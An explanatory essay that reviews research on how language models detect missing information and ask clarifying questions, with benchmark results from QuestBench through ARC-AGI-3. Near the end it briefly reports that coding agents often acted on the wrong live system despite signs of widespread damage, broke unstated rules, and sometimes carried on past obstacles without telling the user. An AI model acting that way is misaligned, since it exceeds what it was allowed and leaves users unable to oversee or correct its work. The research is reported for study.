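Li and colleagues ran their experiments between June 2024 and March 2025. The table shows the share of problems on which four of the models picked a right question when the prompt included no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Arithmetic in equations | Arithmetic in words |
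|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |

All four models scored above 80% on arithmetic and below 50% on logic and planning. Part of the difference is due to problem size, since the arithmetic problems had only three or four variables on average. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its planning score from 7.5% to 34.0%. These scores are out of date, because they describe models from 2024 and the first months of 2025.

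The comparison with breadth-first search in the same results has dated less. This conventional algorithm, which explores every route one step at a time, found a right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems when it could search ten steps deep. It involves no learning, so it is a level 4 method in the terms used earlier. Its success gives some support to Marcus's view that symbols do some jobs better. However, the algorithm was given problems already in symbolic form, and somebody would have to translate a problem stated in ordinary English before it could search for a question.

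### Solving a problem and seeing what it lacks

A model might pick the wrong question because the puzzle is too hard for it. To check this, Li and colleagues put a missing fact back into each problem and had the models solve the complete version. They recalculated each model's question-picking score using only the problems it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score on planning problems rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, and GPT-4o's rose from 24.5% to 33.4%. Scores on logic problems barely changed. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability may be necessary for asking the right question but may not be sufficient.

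The logic half of this test is weaker than it looks because a model could often pass by guessing. Every answer was true or false, and a problem could have several complete versions, one for each fact that would fill the gap. The problem stayed in the count if the model solved any of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed on all 1,150 logic problems, so the filter removed nothing and could not have changed their scores. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 of them, but on only one of the 7,500 planning problems.

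Planning is a fairer test, because a model is unlikely to produce a correct plan by luck. The best model still picked a wrong question in nearly half of the planning problems it could solve. So a score on complete problems overstates how well a model performs when a fact is missing.

Some of the gap may come from having to do much more of the same kind of reasoning, so it doesn't show that asking is a separate ability these networks lacked. Solving a complete logic problem takes one chain of deductions. Confirming that a question is right takes two, one showing that a yes would settle the target and another showing that a no would. With 38 candidate questions, a model that checks them all has up to 76 chains to work through. Extra time to reason could close the part of the gap that comes from this additional work.

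Li and colleagues also tested whether models could detect incomplete problems. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" to the incomplete ones. Of the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied "not sure" to only 4.6% of the full set, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. In practice this may be the more serious failure, since a model that doesn't detect a gap is unlikely to ask about it.

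### Several missing facts

Real problems often lack more than one fact. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published MT-InfoSeek, which extends the same approach to 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They write k for the number of facts in the smallest sufficient set, so the egg problem has k = 1. Outside arithmetic, a problem usually comes in several versions that start from the same information but have different answers, so always guessing the most likely answer doesn't work. Counting every version, MT-InfoSeek has 9,006 tasks.

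An arithmetic example from Huang and colleagues has these constraints:

TF = 3C
F3 = TF − F1 − F2

The known value is F2 = 25 and the target is F3. The problem can be pictured as a farm where each of C chickens eats three cups of feed a day over three meals, with TF as the day's total and F3 as the last meal. Substituting gives F3 = 3C − F1 − 25, which has two unknowns, so k = 2 and the model must ask for both F1 and C. If it is told only that C is 20, then F3 = 35 − F1, and the last meal could be anything up to 35 cups. If it is also told that F1 is 15, the answer is 20. The model may ask only for basic quantities, so it can't save a step by asking for TF. The problem also includes quantities labelled W as a distraction.

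Arithmetic problems of this kind are no longer much of a test. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, got all the facts it needed at least 99.8% of the time, with one to four missing. It also got them all every time on a harder set that Huang and colleagues wrote after finding the original set too easy.

Huang and colleagues first asked models how many facts were missing from logic problems, without letting them ask for any. The models almost never answered that a problem was complete, but they tended to underestimate the number of missing facts. When two were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three.

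Telling a model how many facts were missing didn't help it much in identifying them. With three missing, GPT-5 named exactly the right set 17.5% of the time when it could choose how many to name, and 16.5% when the prompt asked for three. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved every complete logic problem it was given, but when told that exactly two facts were missing, it picked the right pair only about a fifth of the time. The Qwen result is better evidence than the 2025 ablation that a model can reason well from a full set of facts and still fail to identify which ones it lacks, because guessing would almost certainly not get hundreds of true-or-false answers right.

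These scores look somewhat worse because the test sometimes barred the most natural question. Most of the logic problems have several smallest sufficient sets, eight on average, but Huang and colleagues designated one as correct and barred questions that belonged to the others. When they reran four models with other designated sets, the models obtained enough information up to 7.2 percentage points more often with three facts missing, although most of the changes were within the normal variation between runs.

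### What happens when models can ask

In the main part of MT-InfoSeek, a model asks for one fact at a time, gets an answer, and decides whether to ask again or give its solution. The next table shows final sufficiency, the share of tasks in which the model got enough information. The biology problems involve networks of genes that switch one another on and off. The model has the switching rules and must ask for the genes' starting states until it can tell which stable pattern the network will reach.

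| Model | Logic, one fact missing | Logic, three missing | Genes, one missing | Genes, four missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 38.0% | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% | 72.9% | 10.6% |

GPT-5 could rarely name the three missing facts in advance, but it nearly always obtained them through questions, partly because it asked more than it needed to. It averaged 4.7 questions when three would have been enough, and in 81.5% of these tasks it kept asking after it could have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.2 questions and often stopped too soon. MT-InfoSeek doesn't penalise extra questions, whereas the Microsoft diagnosis benchmark would have charged for them.

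The ranking reverses on the gene problems. When four facts were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked roughly four questions and usually had enough information, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 questions and did much worse. A model's result on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to how well it asks questions on another.

Final accuracy can mislead here, as it did with MediQ. On logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough information only 38% of the time but answered correctly 69.8% of the time. Every answer was either true or false, so a model that was right whenever it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise would score 38 + 31 = 69%.

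Some of the early stopping was easy to fix. Huang and colleagues reran the logic tasks that had three missing facts, but rejected any answer given before the third question. The model still chose its own questions. Final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 85.8% to 88.7% for GPT-5-mini, though the smaller gain could be chance. Huang and colleagues see a "latent capability" in the weaker models' gains. The medical models in Fang and colleagues' study also did better when the researchers made them wait. By rejecting an answer, however, Huang and colleagues also told the model that it didn't yet know enough.

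With the same total number of questions, models generally got enough information more often when they could read each reply before choosing the next question than when they asked everything at once. A reply can also change how many more questions are needed. Suppose an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it is a shark and the model needs no more questions. If it doesn't, the model still has to ask whether it lays eggs and, if it does, whether it has feathers.

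A bad first question did little harm. In logic tasks with two or three facts missing, models that asked for an unhelpful fact first and a needed one second obtained enough information almost as often as when they began well. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. Asking one question at a time generally helped, but in the harder arithmetic set some smaller models did worse that way because they gave up and guessed.

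### Asking in the wrong order

ClinGuide-MT, the medical part of MT-InfoSeek, comes from 59 diagnostic decision trees, in which each finding determines which one is relevant next. For pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. When three facts were missing and GPT-5-mini gathered all of them, it gave the right recommendation in 82% of cases if it followed the tree's order and in 62% if it didn't.

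Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when a model gathers every fact it needs. But the same three facts lead to the same recommendation in any order. A model that asks in the guideline's order probably knows the guideline, which would also help it make the right recommendation. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they gave GPT-5-mini all 59 decision trees to consult, its overall accuracy on these tasks rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. In cases where it gathered every fact, it was right 98% of the time when it asked in the correct order and 93% when it didn't. The 93% is based on only 15 cases, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. In a real clinic, a bad order would cause other problems that these tasks don't measure, such as an unnecessary scan.

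### Twenty Questions

The general-knowledge part is the game of Twenty Questions. It has no list of permitted questions, so a model has to compose its own. GPT-5-mini answered the questions, and GPT-5 identified 54% of a mixed set of animals, places, foods and objects, and 42% of a second set of objects only.

Most models' early questions quickly established the broad category and reduced uncertainty. Uncertainty then levelled off, as the models had trouble telling apart the few similar candidates that were left. Some failures came from how the models used the answers rather than from the questions they asked. When Huang and colleagues had other models make the final guess from the same finished conversations, stronger models identified the object more often. In one game the answers pointed to something like a bear, but the model went back to candidates that earlier replies had excluded.

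### Choosing a question by calculation

Two methods from 2025 address both weaknesses by explicitly tracking the remaining possibilities and calculating which question would narrow them down most. They measure this by expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026).

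Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied it to Twenty Questions without retraining any model. On each turn their software does the following:

1. It has the language model list varied possible answers, then removes any that conflict with an earlier reply.
2. It has the model propose several questions.
3. It estimates each question's expected information gain over the remaining possibilities.
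4. It asks the question with the highest gain and records the reply.

Information gain can also be calculated from the replies:

gain = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the answer were known

This version is easier to estimate because there may be thousands of possible people but only a few possible replies. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century, and the remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. For the question "Is this person European?", the uncertainty about the reply is 0.97 bits, because the candidates split almost evenly. Knowing the person's name would reduce that uncertainty to 0.17 bits on average, so the gain is 0.80 bits.

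The reply to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits. But knowing that the person was Obama or Irwin would hardly help predict it. The uncertainty would still be 0.88 bits, so asking gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether he was born in the nineteenth century gains nothing, because an earlier reply already ruled that out.

The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the same model to ask the next question. The rate more than doubled in over half of the combinations of model and subject, and it never fell. The step that removes conflicting possibilities was essential. When models such as GPT-4o listed possibilities given the whole conversation, they regularly included some that earlier replies had excluded, and did so more often as the conversation got longer. Yet the same language model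 caught these mistakes when it checked one possibility against one earlier question at a time.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used a version of the board game Battleship. A Captain has to find hidden ships on a grid of 64 squares and can either fire at a square or ask a yes/no question. A Spotter, who can see the whole board, answers. The software generates many boards that fit everything known so far, and the language model turns each proposed question into a short computer program. Running the program on all the boards gives p, the probability that the true reply is yes. The Spotter may make a mistake with probability ε, so the gain is

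H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability q. If the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A question with a yes on only a tenth of the boards gains about 0.21.

Grand and colleagues also gave the Captain a rule for when to stop asking questions. The software calculates the chance that the best available shot will hit now, and the chance it expects after one more question. It discounts the later chance slightly to account for the delay, and asks only if the discounted chance is still higher. For example, if the best shot has a 40% chance now and would have a 60% chance after a question, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the 60% to 54%, so the Captain should ask.

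Without the added software, 18.5% of the questions from Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o could not yield new information. The software almost eliminated such questions. With all the additions, Llama 4 Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, while costing about 1% as much as GPT-5. Some of this improvement came from the software also choosing where to fire. But the information gained per question also rose by up to 0.227 bits, reaching 94.2% of the maximum possible with an unreliable Spotter. In the guessing game Guess Who?, the same approach raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate by 42.4 percentage points.

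### Absent or unused

In both methods, the software chose among questions that the language model had written, so it could pick a good question only if the model had already proposed one. The network's parameters stayed the same, so this is a level 2 change. It is strong evidence that even fairly weak models could already produce useful questions. They were bad at telling the useful ones from the rest while taking all the earlier replies into account.

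A critic can fairly answer that this is most of what asking the right question means, since a good interviewer has to judge which questions matter. People supplied that judgement to Llama 4 Scout as a formula. GPT-5 is harder for the critic to explain, because it matched or beat the average human player at Battleship without any of this software. A language model can evidently acquire much of what the weaker models lacked.

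Both methods look only one question ahead, which can fail when several facts are missing. Suppose the target is true when exactly one of two unknown facts is true, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. Learning either fact alone leaves the target at 50%, so the expected gain is zero, although learning both would settle it. A program that asks only while some question has a positive expected gain would stop without asking anything. Planning several questions ahead avoids this, but the computation grows so quickly that Grand and colleagues planned only one ahead.

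The calculation also needs a set of possibilities to compare. The rules of Battleship define every legal board, so a program can generate as many as it needs. In Twenty Questions, the language model supplies the candidates, which partly answers Etzioni's complaint about AlphaGo. But if the model omits the right person, a high-scoring question may only separate the wrong candidates from each other.

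## Search and coding agents given ambiguous requests

QuestBench left out ambiguous requests, but people often make them in ordinary use. An agent that receives one can ask the user what they meant, search for more information, or settle on one reading and carry on. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose among these options. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, comes from Tencent and Tsinghua University and is mostly in Chinese.

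DiscoBench has 211 tasks, with 463 ambiguous points between them. Each task is a chain of questions, called checkpoints, in which one answer leads to the next question. At every checkpoint the agent can search the web, ask the user or answer. A second language model plays the user and gives a prepared clue if the agent asks about the right thing. There are four types of ambiguity:

- Several things fit the description, such as two award-winning games by the same company.
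- The answer depends on a date or version. A footballer came on as a substitute in two matches in the spring of 2018, for example, and replaced a different player each time.
- The request doesn't give the standard to apply. One task mentions the top three beer festivals, which could mean the world's (including Munich's) or China's (including Harbin's).
- The request contains a factual error. One calls a country the "Land of Hajimi", a made-up nickname, when the user meant the Netherlands, the "Land of Windmills".

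ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best of the eleven models, with 43.1% of its final answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.8%. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity, the five models they retested improved by 26.8 to 40.2 percentage points. Gemini reached 81.0%, cutting its errors by about two-thirds, so it could usually find the facts once the request made clear which ones the user wanted.

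These scores don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests. Every task contains one to three ambiguous points, and Tao and colleagues dropped some candidate tasks that a test agent had solved without asking.

### From a vague word to a wrong date

One task about video games shows how an unresolved ambiguity can lead to a wrong answer. In the original version, a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. It is a sequel, and the publisher of the earlier game also has a web game that was among the ten most anticipated of 2012. The question is when the purchase of this web game's first licensed agents became official. The version shown to the AI agent replaces both awards with "won an award".

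An agent that asks when it should would go through four steps:

1. It finds two award-winning Pathea games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and asks which one the user means. The user remembers the bronze prize, which points to *Sandrock*.
2. It finds that *Sandrock* is the sequel to a game published by Shenzhen ZQ Game.
3. It finds three award-winning ZQ games, *War of Resistance*, *Drawn Sword* and *Jingtian Zhanshen Online*, and asks again. The user remembers the 2012 award, which points to the third.
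4. It looks up the purchase and answers 26 June 2013.

Suppose the agent picks *War of Resistance* at the third step without asking a question. It then searches for the agents of the wrong game, and any date it finds is the answer to a different question. The mistake is hard to notice because *War of Resistance* is a ZQ game and won an award. Tao and colleagues instead illustrate the problem with the first step, where an agent might choose *Portia*. A careful agent could catch that error, because *Portia* is the earlier game and the task is about a sequel.

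The example comes from the benchmark's design and isn't a record of a particular run. In an actual run, the simulated user confirms each right answer at a checkpoint and replies "wrong" to a wrong one, which ends the task. A real user would probably see only the final date, so a real agent would get less help and could make more errors after the first.

### Searching, asking and guessing

Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all nine had reached. When the models searched and then asked, they passed 93.4% of the time on average. They passed 56.5% of the time when they guessed after three or fewer searches, and 51.9% when they guessed after more than three.

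The models chose their own behaviour, so these differences don't cleanly measure the effects of that behaviour. Much of the advantage of asking also came from the test's design, because the user's clue was written to single out the right answer. Still, the high pass rate shows that the models could use a clue once they had it.

The gap between the two kinds of guessing is weaker evidence. Agents probably search longer at harder checkpoints, which would lower the success rate of long searches even if searching did no harm. One of the nine models, MiniMax M2.7, did slightly better after more searching, and some of the other models' figures come from fewer than 30 cases. Tao and colleagues suggest that long searches often mean an agent has found several candidates and is unsure which is right, but doesn't ask. That is plausible, but an agent may also keep searching because it has found nothing.

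Warning the agents about ambiguity improved their detection of it much more than their final accuracy. The standard prompt already included an instruction to ask if a search couldn't settle the answer. A second prompt added that the tasks usually had several candidates and that the user held the facts needed to choose between them. The detection score, F1, combines the share of ambiguous points a model asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted. Averaged over ten models, it rose from 45.3% to 64.9% with the second prompt, while final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. An agent has to get every checkpoint right to finish a task, so catching one more ambiguity may not change the result.

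The change in accuracy also varied widely between models. Gemini's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Even Gemini gained only about 12 points, compared with 40 when the ambiguity was removed altogether.

Without the warning, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max averaged 0.07 questions per task, or fewer than twenty over the whole benchmark, but 94.7% of them were about the right ambiguity, possibly because it asked only in the most obvious cases. When Tao and colleagues raised Doubao's reasoning setting from medium to high, the share of ambiguous points it caught rose from 37.2% to 47.3%.

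### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models recognise an ambiguity and whether they act on it. They used 1,000 questions that people had already labelled, 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Su and Cardie first had ten models answer the questions and, separately, judge whether each one was ambiguous.

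GPT-4o judged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but asked for clarification only 0.5% of the time when answering them. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages reduced that to zero. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it.

GPT-4o recognised ambiguity less well than the 80.3% suggests, because it also called 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous. On an equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions, it would have been right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, so ambiguity did not make it more likely to ask. All ten models are now old.

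Sometimes a system is right not to ask for clarification. A good reply to "Who played Annie?" might list the three films and their actresses, which would save the user a turn. Such a reply counts as an ordinary answer in Su and Cardie's categories. Listing the possible answers works when they are few and short, but a coding agent can't sensibly write a different program for every reading of a request.

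### Coding agents

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python software. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that left out details such as error messages and code. An agent then tried to fix the problem using the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. In the third condition, the prompt required the agent to ask questions.

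All six models did better when they asked questions than when they worked from the summary alone, by up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 80% of their full-report success rates, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61%, partly because its full-report success rate was much higher than its predecessor's.

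Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether the agents would ask questions when they had a choice. They gave each agent a mixture of full reports and summaries, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The mildest prompt said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked.

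| Model | Summary, mild prompt | Full report, mild prompt | Summary, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good agent would ask often about the summaries and rarely about the full reports. Only Claude Sonnet 4 did this well, and only with the strong prompt. Llama asked about both equally often, so encouraging it to ask led to more questions but didn't improve its judgement. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged it more, which is hard to explain.

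Models also differed in how well they used the information they got. By one measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku obtained almost the same amount of new information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the problems and Haiku fixed 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder did worse in cases where the user told it which files to change, and it often searched the code for them anyway.

### Whether training discourages questions

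Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask questions because their training rewards answers that people rate as helpful. They don't test this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a grader gives one point for the expected answer and nothing for any other response. A guess scores half a point on average, while a question scores nothing because the grader treats it as the final response. If someone replies to the question and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, asking scores 0.9 points on average, so guessing scores higher only when nobody answers the model's questions during training.

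Some evidence comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either the goal or a necessary fact from standard problems and gave them to five models trained to reason at length. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the prompt told them they could. They asked about at most 8% of the complete problems, so they could often tell when something was missing. The researchers also trained models to ask, and found that including long reasoning in the training examples could make them less likely to do so. This fits the explanation, since most such reasoning ends in a solution.

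Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally good at fixing fully described problems, but Qwen never asked questions about the summaries, while Claude asked about most of them. Coding ability therefore doesn't explain the difference. Neither does the basic method, since both are large neural networks that generate text one token at a time. Training is the most likely cause, but this comparison can't show which part of it matters.

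A lack of reward for asking doesn't explain everything. Llama often asked questions and GPT-4o often called requests ambiguous, but both did so almost regardless of whether any information was missing. Rewarding questions would make such models ask more without helping them tell when a question is needed.

### Training models to ask

The most direct test is to change the reward. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. Each task came with an objective, some background, a recommended procedure and a description of the finished document, but the model saw only the objective and background. It could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who had all four parts, and GPT-4o then wrote the document.

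Huang, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters. They gave each question a reward of 1 if the user's answer drew on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. They rewarded each question separately because the quality of a long document is a poor guide to which question helped.

After this training, the documents met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 50% when the untrained Qwen model asked the questions and 51% when GPT-4o did. Training the same Qwen model to imitate invented conversations lowered the score to 46%. Human judges preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. For outlines of the finished documents, the figures were 50% and 22%. Only three people judged 30 pairs, so these preference figures are rough.

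This is a level 2 change, since the network stayed the same and only its training signal was new. It shows that reward can improve a model's questions, but the reward is crude. It gives equal credit for uncovering a trivial hidden detail and a vital one, and it has no penalty for taking up the user's time. For a maths lesson plan, the trained model asked the user how to create a "flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the students. The simulated user could answer because it had the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might have expected the model to work that out.

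Huang, Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of tasks, so it is unknown whether the skill transfers to other kinds of work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers some evidence of transfer between agents. It trained a separate model to ask questions on an agent's behalf, rewarding it for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal. Success rates rose by an average of 3.7% with about 0.3 extra steps per task, and the method worked with different agents. But computing the reward requires the user's true goal, which is available in a simulation and usually not in real use.

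*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for information gain with one for the final result. It separately measures how often the model asks questions when requests are ambiguous and when they are clear, which would reveal whether the model had just learned to ask more.

Training on examples sometimes works better than reinforcement learning. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which object a speaker meant. When this took two questions, a model trained on examples asked the right number and answered correctly 85.9% of the time. Two models trained by reinforcement learning did so 66.0% and 62.3% of the time. When three questions were needed, the figures were 47.9%, 25.0% and 20.0%. The examples were presumably better than the invented conversations that had made Qwen worse, because this task has a known best number of questions. The reinforcement-learning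 models tended to stop too early, as some models did in MT-InfoSeek.

### What newer models do

Companies have released stronger models since the DiscoBench tests. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, Anthropic intended Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the Claude model in those tests, to flag uncertainty more often. The best evidence on later models comes from software development.

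*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client. It then writes the software without further help, while a separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed every test on 67% of the jobs. The corresponding figures were 84.3% and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 84.0% and 63% for Claude Opus 5.

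Recent models can therefore find out most of what a client wants, at least when they are told to ask, as they were here. The benchmark doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-6 Astra helped write the questions about the client's requirements, which may have given it a small advantage.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks whose goal, context or rules were deliberately vague or missing. The agents decided for themselves whether to ask for clarification. How often they asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so how often a model asks in one harness may be a poor guide to how often it will ask in another.

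Missing or vague goals reduced the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody replied. Missing or vague rules reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed all the rules fell by 73.0 points, as agents usually finished the task but broke a rule. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated that with full answers to their questions, the agents would have completed much of the unfinished work, but most of the rule violations would have remained. A missing rule doesn't stop an agent from working, so the agent has a less obvious reason to ask about it than about a missing goal.

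An agent may also run into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and carry on without mentioning it. As with an unasked question, the user then can't supply what the agent needs, because they don't know it is missing.

### When a question isn't worth the user's time

Asking also takes the user's time. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct result from 60% to 90%, and a wrong result would waste 20 minutes. Asking would save six minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption and the answer together take the user less than that. If the user could spot and fix the mistake in two minutes, asking would save only 36 seconds on average, and the agent should usually guess.

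*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model asks fewer questions when the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given tasks with important details missing, along with different descriptions of the user. Told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. Told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for each of the 124. With the busy executive, the model mostly dropped less useful questions, but it also dropped some useful ones.

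Models also differ in how efficiently they ask. On the same tasks, asking questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked at least twice as many. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked for technical details that the person reporting the problem often wouldn't know, which wastes that person's time even when the details are important.

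Questions are most valuable when a wrong guess could do serious damage, as when an agent has access to a company's live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested versions of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 kinds of task based on real incidents. When it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could cause widespread damage only weakly affected what they did.

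## ARC-AGI-3, a test of games without instructions

In the tests described so far, somebody, such as a patient or a client, usually knew the missing fact, and an agent could ask for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games with nobody to ask, so a player has to press keys and see what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released it in March 2026. Its two predecessors used static puzzles, in which the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

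*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, explains the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. AI models receive a prompt stating that they are playing a game and should try to win, but it doesn't explain the rules, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

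A player must therefore explore the game, work out how it behaves, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each action works as a question, and the next screen shows the result. The player also has to think of possible rules, whereas in Battleship the rules are known. This is much closer to the work that Etzioni complained people had done for AlphaGo in advance.

The designers tried to stop players from relying on what they already know. The games use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with aims, and contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the opening levels are deliberately easy. Random play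 wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its annual competition. These 110 private games are harder than the public ones and work differently.

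### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people seeing the same game for the first time. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the system's own number of actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for the level, not 10%. (The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but the formula as printed allows about 132%.)

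The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels doesn't make up for failing the later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 40 and level 3 in 25, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 64%, 0 and 0, and the weights add up to 15, so its score for the game is

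(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15 = 3.42 / 15 = 22.8%

An agent that finished all five levels but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, which is nearly the same. So a score of 25% doesn't mean that a system solved a quarter of the games.

### What people can do

The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, who received $115 to $140 for a session and $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level without help. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection rule.

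Most people can't solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public ones. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The figures for all 25 games add up to 145 finished attempts out of 342, or 42%. The private games are harder.

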